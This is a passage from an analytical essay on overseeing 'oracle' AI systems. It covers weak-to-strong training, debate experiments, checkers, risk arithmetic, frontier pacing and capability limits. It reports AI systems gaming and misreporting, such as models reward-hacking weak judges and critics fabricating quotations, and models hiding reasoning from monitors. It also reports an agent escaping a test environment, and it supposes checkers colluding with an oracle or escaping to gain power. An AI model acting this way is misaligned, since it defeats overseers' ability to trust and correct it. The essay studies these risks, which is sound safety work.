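The real odds may be worse, because multiplying the probabilities assumes that the steps are independent. If a model hides its goals well enough to pass, it becomes the checker for the next model and could deliberately approve one that shares those goals. One early failure could therefore corrupt every later step, and the overseers would see only successful checks.

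### Learning from a weaker teacher

Some researchers have asked whether a strong model needs such good supervision. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong models on flawed answers from weaker models and found that the strong models could outperform the weaker ones. They reasoned that a strong model should already be capable of the task, so training only has to draw out that ability. Ideally, its answers would differ from the weaker model's where those are wrong.

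Later work has clarified when this can happen. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical limits on the student's errors and finds that they depend mainly on how good the teacher is and on what the training rewards. A student that trains for too long starts to copy the teacher's mistakes. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites studies that try to combine the method with debate, and others that test whether it still works when the data change or contain misleading patterns.

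The method has a serious weakness for oracles. An oracle trained on its overseers' best answers might learn to say either what is true or what the overseers would say. The second would fit the training answers better, because it would reproduce the overseers' mistakes. The overseers could tell the difference only on questions where they later discover that they were wrong. Even if the training works, it doesn't let them check a particular answer. Burns and colleagues present the method as a complement to others such as debate, in which the strong system helps its overseers judge better.

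### Experiments with judges in 2026

Several experiments in 2026 tested whether debate helps weaker judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology. About half began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which argued for opposite answers, raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer, accuracy fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

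This is encouraging, but the judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time, and guessing would have made them wrong half the time. Their verdicts were more accurate when the researchers combined them and gave more weight to confident judges. Accuracy by this measure rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. Individual judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right three-quarters of the time, but they made up little more than a quarter of the judges. Overseers could choose to act only on confident verdicts, but they would then have to leave most questions undecided.

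A system trying to win a debate can also exploit its judges' weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026), 369 people read debates about detective stories in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to include jargon, logical fallacies or unnecessary length, or to put more emphasis on information the judges had already seen. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether that side was right or wrong. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the average rewrite would probably have less effect. But an oracle trained to win debates would have an incentive to search for the most effective speeches.

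When the judges are weaker AI models, the results are mixed. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could have been chance. They also had panels of AI judges discuss their verdicts. In panels of three copies of one model, a judge who alone had the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer switched to the right one 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, the lone wrong judge was more likely to switch than the lone right one. Overseers who want a panel should mix their models and count the votes before any discussion.

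*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests why debate helps some judges and not others. In its experiments, one model proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, a critic said whether it was correct, and a weaker model judged it. The critic helped in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just repeating them. With the critic's help, these judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. A single critique worked as well as a longer exchange. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but overseers could easily test for both conditions before relying on a critic.

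These experiments used models that had already been trained. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of using a weaker judge's verdicts to train a model. Their model solved mathematics problems, and a smaller model from the same Gemini family judged whether its answers were right. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks that imitated the judge or a critic.

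Adding a critic trained to persuade the judge that the solution was wrong kept the judge reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it using the correct answers. More importantly, its accuracy no longer collapsed as training continued. Overseers who don't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training, so they need a method that remains safe if training runs too long.

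But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing at great length, so the researchers limited its critiques to 150 words. This stopped the tactic but also prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors fully. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions did not change what it learned, because it was rewarded for winning. Kenton and colleagues warn that people judging a superhuman system could face quite different failures from those that occur when a small model judges a larger, related one.

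### When the checkers need checking

AI checkers help most when they find problems that people can confirm. Suppose an oracle proposes a drug, and an AI critic objects that it will damage heart muscle and that a two-day test on cells would show this. The hospital can run the test without trusting either system. Here premise 2 can be false, because doctors working with the critic can match an oracle they could not have judged alone.

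If the critic reports that it found nothing wrong, the hospital has nothing to test. The drug may be safe, the critic may have missed the danger, or it may be helping the oracle. The hospital could ask a third system to examine the critic, but it would then have to decide whether to trust that system. Once the overseers have to take a checker's word for something, they face the same dilemma with the checker as with the oracle. Premise 2 applies to the checker too, because it is more capable than they are and might have goals of its own.

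A weaker model is a safer checker because people can test it more thoroughly and it is less able to carry out a complicated deception, but it will also miss more flaws. A model as strong as the oracle would catch more, but if developers trained it in the same way, it might have acquired the same goals. A strong model from another company would be more independent, although it might still share some of the oracle's blind spots.

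The hospital also has to decide what to do about objections that its doctors can't assess. If it rejects a drug whenever the critic raises such an objection, a misaligned critic can block any drug, just as one oracle can veto answers by disagreeing. If the hospital ignores these objections, it loses the critic's help on the hardest questions, which were its main reason for wanting a critic.

The hospital can partly test this method before anyone switches on the oracle. It could collect old drug proposals with known dangers, hide the trial results from the critic and the doctors, and count how many dangers the critic finds and the doctors confirm. A low score would be enough to reject the method, but a high score would be weaker evidence that it works, because nobody designed those drugs to deceive a critic, and a misaligned oracle could choose a danger that this particular critic tends to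 miss.

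## Deciding whether to run the oracle and how capable to let it become

Even a critic that finds every known danger in a test might miss the next one, so at some point someone has to decide how much risk the oracle is worth. Let B be the benefit of running it if nothing goes wrong, L the loss if its safeguards fail, and p the probability that they fail. If not running the oracle counts as zero, the expected value of running it is

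(1 − p) × B − p × L.

This is positive only if

p < B / (B + L).

Suppose B is 1 and L is 1,000, so that one failure would cancel the benefit of a thousand successes. Running the oracle then makes sense only if p is below about 0.1%. An unrestricted oracle with a 0.5% chance of failure has an expected value of about −4.0. If its overseers add a restriction that halves the benefit but cuts the chance of failure to 0.04%, the expected value becomes

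0.9996 × 0.5 − 0.0004 × 1,000 ≈ +0.1.

The overseers give up half of what they wanted from the oracle and are still much better off, because the possible loss is so much larger than the benefit.

The restricted oracle passes only narrowly. Halving the benefit also halves the highest acceptable chance of failure, to about 0.05%. If the true chance were 0.06% instead of 0.04%, the expected value would be about −0.1. By the same arithmetic as for spot checks, overseers would need about 6,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that p is below 0.05%. If p is the chance of failure per year of use, that means 6,000 years of realistic trials. Overseers could run many copies at once, but an oracle that can recognise a test might pass every trial.

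Overseers therefore have to rely partly on arguments, which can be wrong. Suppose engineers calculate that a box has a 0.04% chance of failing, but there is a 1% chance that they have overlooked something, in which case it fails 10% of the time. The overall chance of failure is

0.99 × 0.04% + 0.01 × 10% ≈ 0.14%,

nearly three times the acceptable level. Most of this risk comes from the possible mistake in the calculation, so a second team of engineers might do more good than a second lock.

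The result also depends on whose losses count. A company can't lose more than it owns. If the company would lose 50 in a disaster and everyone else would lose 950, the unrestricted oracle is worth about +0.7 to the company, assuming it keeps the whole benefit, and −4.0 to the world. Its managers could therefore want to run the oracle even if they were completely honest about the risk.

Counting "not running" as zero assumes that nobody else will run an oracle. If a rival is about to run the unrestricted one, the outcome is −4.0 even if a cautious lab does nothing. Launching the restricted oracle would improve that by 4.1 if it won over the rival's customers and the rival gave up, but by only 0.1 if the rival went ahead anyway. The lab therefore has to predict what the rival will do, and if it already wants to launch, it will be tempted to predict that the rival will give up.

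### Whether any level of capability is both useful and controllable

Overseers can also choose how capable to make the oracle. A more capable one is more useful but harder to control, so the best choice may be somewhere in the middle. These invented figures keep the loss at 1,000:

| Oracle | Benefit | Chance of failure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.1 | 0.001% | +0.09 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.02% | +0.30 |
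| Strong | 1 | 0.5% | −4.0 |

Moving from the weak oracle to the medium one adds 0.4 to the benefit and about 0.2 to the expected loss, while moving from the medium to the strong adds 0.5 to the benefit but 4.8 to the expected loss. Better safeguards could make the strong oracle worth running later.

The table assumes that an oracle becomes useful before it becomes dangerous. If the dilemma holds in full, no oracle fits the medium row, because any oracle able to answer questions its overseers can't is already able to defeat them. That seems false in mathematics, where the systems behind the proofs of 2026 found arguments that people had not, and small programs could still check them. Advice about people is a much harder case. An oracle that predicts voters well enough to be worth consulting may also know how to manipulate its readers, so there may be little or no range of capability in which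 it is both useful and controllable.

The right level of capability also depends on who oversees the oracle. A laboratory with its own statisticians and a good critic could safely question an oracle that would easily mislead a town council.

### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

Some people who build the leading models think those models are already too capable to control. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. In internal tests, the unreleased models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. Some insiders thought this was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new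 models entirely. One researcher said models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully", and that many existing safety methods would then stop working.

The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are probably more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But according to Mills, neither company dismissed the concern in its reply. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said the hardest safety work was still ahead and that it might slow down or hold back even if that required sacrifices.

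The companies' staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Outsiders could still benefit through products for business, science or mathematics. In the extreme case, a company would share only results, as Anthropic did when it published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis but not the model that found it. To outsiders, such a company would look like an oracle, with its employees deciding which questions to ask and which answers to publish.

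This arrangement prevents criminals from using the model directly and keeps it where engineers can switch it off. But a model that answers outsiders only through published results may still be an agent inside the company, where it can write code and run experiments on the company's computers, so the company still needs the box. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. Past incidents support this. Mills notes that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

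Another danger of internal use is that people may understand less about each new model if the previous one did most of the work of building it. Companies have a strong reason to use models this way, since how to build a better model is one of the most valuable things they can ask their best one. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a small experiment to slow this down. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on improving future models. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its trained parameters.

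Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait wholly inadequate. Even if dangerous capabilities were still six generations away when models start improving themselves, which he considers optimistic, six waits would delay them by only 84 days. The wait could still be useful if the company spent it testing the model and was prepared to extend it when the results were bad, since two weeks gives people time to look for problems but probably not to fix a serious one.

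### OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI may exceed people

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, proposed a more general limit. They argue that developers should keep building smarter AI but restrict how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes their two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

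According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, they write that even if developers build perfectly aligned AI, something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". If they are right, it would not be enough to make premise 4 false by building an oracle with no reason to defeat its safeguards, since people could still lose control to it.

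A perfectly aligned oracle would presumably stop when its overseers told it to, so in one sense they would keep control. But suppose a government has followed an oracle's advice on pensions, hospitals and defence for twenty years, and no official can explain the reasons for any of it. The officials could switch the oracle off, but they would have no idea whether they should, or how to run the country afterwards. They would be in the position of Wiener's operator, who has the switch but lacks the information to decide whether to use it. This is a good reason to want advice that people can understand. But the problem arises only if people keep relying on answers they can't follow, so limiting how they use the oracle might help as much as limiting the oracle itself.

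OpenAI would make the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. One common method is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Developers avoid rewarding or punishing this reasoning during training, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave three reasons why this method was becoming less reliable, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Reasoning now blends with communication that OpenAI has to supervise, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. A threshold based on monitoring could therefore stop development quite soon if companies applied it strictly.

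### Perplexity as a yardstick

A limit also needs a measure of capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Let pᵢ be the probability that a model gives to the piece of text that actually comes next at position i. Over N positions,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ).

If the model gives the correct next word a probability of one in four every time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better for both.

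Pachocki argues that developers' many techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from one process, training a predictor on a very large amount of text. If so, measuring how well a model predicts text should show how much intelligence developers have to work with. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's measure and that the company's latest models score below 0.8. These figures must be logarithms of perplexity, since perplexity itself can't be below 1. As the figures fell, the models progressed from fluent conversation to expert hacking and then to open problems in mathematics.

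Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes shared measures and publishes Anthropic's loss curve, but argues that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The most serious problem is that loss measures only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and not the reinforcement learning that later teaches it to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), adds another of Kaplan's comparisons, in which GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first.

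Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, because a company could change its training so that the loss looked worse without making the model less capable. His remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

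OpenAI's figures support the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. A limit just beyond GPT-4 would have permitted nearly all the progress made between the two models.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much a limit might slow progress. Among reasoning models whose trained parameters are public, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as at the frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a year's progress would take about two years under a fixed limit. Ivanov warns that it might not hold, and companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else, so two years is closer to the best case.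 Even so, an extra year for safety research could be valuable.

Comparing models across companies is harder still, because each company measures loss on its own data. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves can be compared only by shape, not by height. A common limit on loss would need a shared test text that every company kept out of its training data.

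A more basic problem for someone designing an oracle is that perplexity measures only the oracle, while the danger comes from the capability gap between the oracle and whoever checks it. Perplexity also doesn't predict which skill will appear next. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would arrive at which score. Kaplan wants companies to also track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Of these, the ability to evade monitoring is closest to what an overseer needs to know, but it is also the hardest to measure if the model has a reason to do badly on the test.

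Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, considers this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because OpenAI did pause training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment. Constantin quotes OpenAI's statement that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". But the risk of losing ground to competitors also gives every company a reason to decide that it hasn't reached the limit yet.

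### Who may put questions to it

Limiting an oracle's capability does little to stop people from misusing the capabilities it still has, so overseers also have to decide who may ask it questions. Ideally an oracle would help everyone with good intentions and nobody else, without having to know who they were. Mattsson and colleagues give an example of why this is difficult. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to suggest ways to make a coworker unhappy. When the user instead claimed to fear such treatment and want to prepare for it, the model listed the tactics to expect, though someone planning to torment a coworker could make the same claim.

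Their theorem about defenders and attackers shows that better wording can't always solve this problem. When one side's gain is the other's loss, an AI that gives both sides the same advice sometimes can't lead the defender to her best strategy without also leading the attacker to his.

A small contest shows the connection between the two strategies. Suppose a museum has a painting worth £3 million in its east room and one worth £1 million in its west room. Each night a guard watches one room and a thief enters one. The guard does best to watch the east room on three nights out of four, at random. The thief then expects £750,000 from either room, so he can't exploit her choice. His own best strategy is to enter the east room with a probability q that leaves her equally badly off whichever room she watches:

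3q = 1 − q, so q = 1/4.

The thief needs no help when there are two rooms, but with thousands of rooms and many possible patrols, finding the guard's strategy could take a lot of computation. Once an oracle publishes that strategy, the thief can see which rooms and patrols matter and find his own strategy by solving a set of linear equations. Computers can divide that work efficiently among many processors, but computer scientists believe the same isn't true of finding the guard's strategy. The theorem assumes that the attacker can solve these equations and any problem the defender can solve.

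Mattsson and colleagues also consider a contest in which the players lack information instead of computing power. A treasure is in one of two places, and each player searches one. If only one of them picks the right place, that player gets all of it, and otherwise they split it. Without advice, each gets half on average. If the oracle tells only the defender where to look, she gets everything when the attacker guesses wrong and half when he guesses right, for an average of three-quarters. If it correctly tells both players, they search the same place and each gets half, so the advice doesn't help the defender.

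Telling people less can sometimes help the defender more. Another of the paper's examples has four equally likely situations. In two, only the defender can profit from knowing the situation, and in the other two only the attacker can. Revealing everything or nothing gives the defender an average of one half, while revealing only the situations that favour her gives her three-quarters. Similarly, a software oracle could announce the flaws that users can fix at once and withhold those that criminals could exploit before anyone had a repair.

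But an oracle's silence can also reveal information. Suppose an oracle publicly confirms which hospitals have strong defences against hackers. Those hospitals benefit, but hackers will conclude that any hospital it doesn't mention is weak. In a similar contest in the paper, the defender's average payoff falls from 2 without the AI to −3.5 with it, even though the AI's goal is to help her. The overseers could prevent this by committing in advance that the oracle will never answer questions about the strength of any hospital's defences.

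The theorem does not apply to questions that involve no opponent, such as how to make a cancer drug. It matters more for computer security, weapons and crime, but even there it rules out only advice that always leads the defender to her best strategy. Deliberately imperfect advice might help her enough while leaving the attacker uncertain, though Mattsson and colleagues expect competition to discourage companies from selling it.

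The more obvious solution is to find out who is asking. Companies already give some of their most capable models to approved organisations first. An oracle could also ask follow-up questions that a real victim could answer easily, or encrypt its advice so that only the defender could read it. Attackers would adapt, perhaps by inventing a history or behaving well for months before asking the question they cared about. Vetting also gives a lot of power to whoever does it, and an oracle that terrorists can't use could still help its owners dominate everyone else. Bostrom accepted in 2005 that those with the right to ask would be in a very powerful position.

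### When other people are building agents

These precautions do nothing to contain a dangerous agent that someone else builds. If such agents are coming anyway, the main value of an oracle may be what its owners can learn from it before then. Bostrom imagined a "wise asker" whose questions would make later steps safer. He thought it might be easier to persuade people to ask a few wise questions first than to persuade them to build a friendly world-changing AI.

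In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell supports building an oracle as the best option if time is short, but not as a permanent solution. If he knew that superintelligence was only a decade away, he would work on an oracle, because it would be simpler than a general-purpose system and therefore more likely to stay under control. But he warns that an oracle might have an incentive to escape, either to get more computing power or to control which questions people ask it.

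The wise asker's plan works best if one careful group has the only oracle for a while. It works much less well if many groups have one for years, since any of them could turn theirs into an agent. Suppose ten groups each have an independent 5% chance per year of doing this recklessly. The chance that at least one does so within five years is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

A group could be tempted to turn its oracle into an agent just because an agent earns more. A company that makes its staff approve every step will lose business to one that lets its system book flights or fix programs by itself.

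The plan also requires enough time to use the answers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, argues that companies need to slow AI development, but that stopping it is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. His proposals for legislation include placing outside evaluators inside the companies and setting speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

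Amodei also hopes to start a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy each other's good practices. When recruits join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies usually then become much more interested in the practice. A company that ran its strongest model as an oracle could use the same pressure to encourage others to do so. Amodei's account of his own company's influence is not strong evidence that this works, and he acknowledges that although a company has more influence when it is ahead, being ahead also accelerates the field.

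This acceleration could easily cancel the benefits of a safe oracle, so a developer can make the world more dangerous even if its box works perfectly. In the example with a loss of 1,000, the restricted oracle is worth +0.1. If launching it makes a rival hurry and raises its chance of disaster from 0.5% to 0.6%, the expected harm is about 1.0, ten times the benefit.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) presents the AI Futures Project's view that making the risks very small would require many years of slowdown. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so the group thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an agreement. If the negotiations failed, it would resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China. It doubts that a year or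 two would be enough to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even if companies use AI to speed up the research.

That doubt applies to the wise asker. An oracle might produce a method for aligning superintelligence within a day, but its owners would still have to find out whether it worked. If they couldn't, they would have to trust the oracle about how to make machines trustworthy, which is the same circular reasoning as in Good's hope for a docile machine. A lead of a few months is therefore more useful for questions whose answers people can confirm in that time.

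Some of those answers would be useful even to careless rivals. Suppose the oracle helped produce a formally verified operating system for containing AI, and the oracle's owners gave that system away. If the system cut a rival's chance of disaster from 0.5% to 0.4%, it would be worth about 1.0 to the world, ten times as much as the restricted oracle's ordinary work. The rival would only have to install software that it could check for itself, without slowing down or agreeing to any limit.
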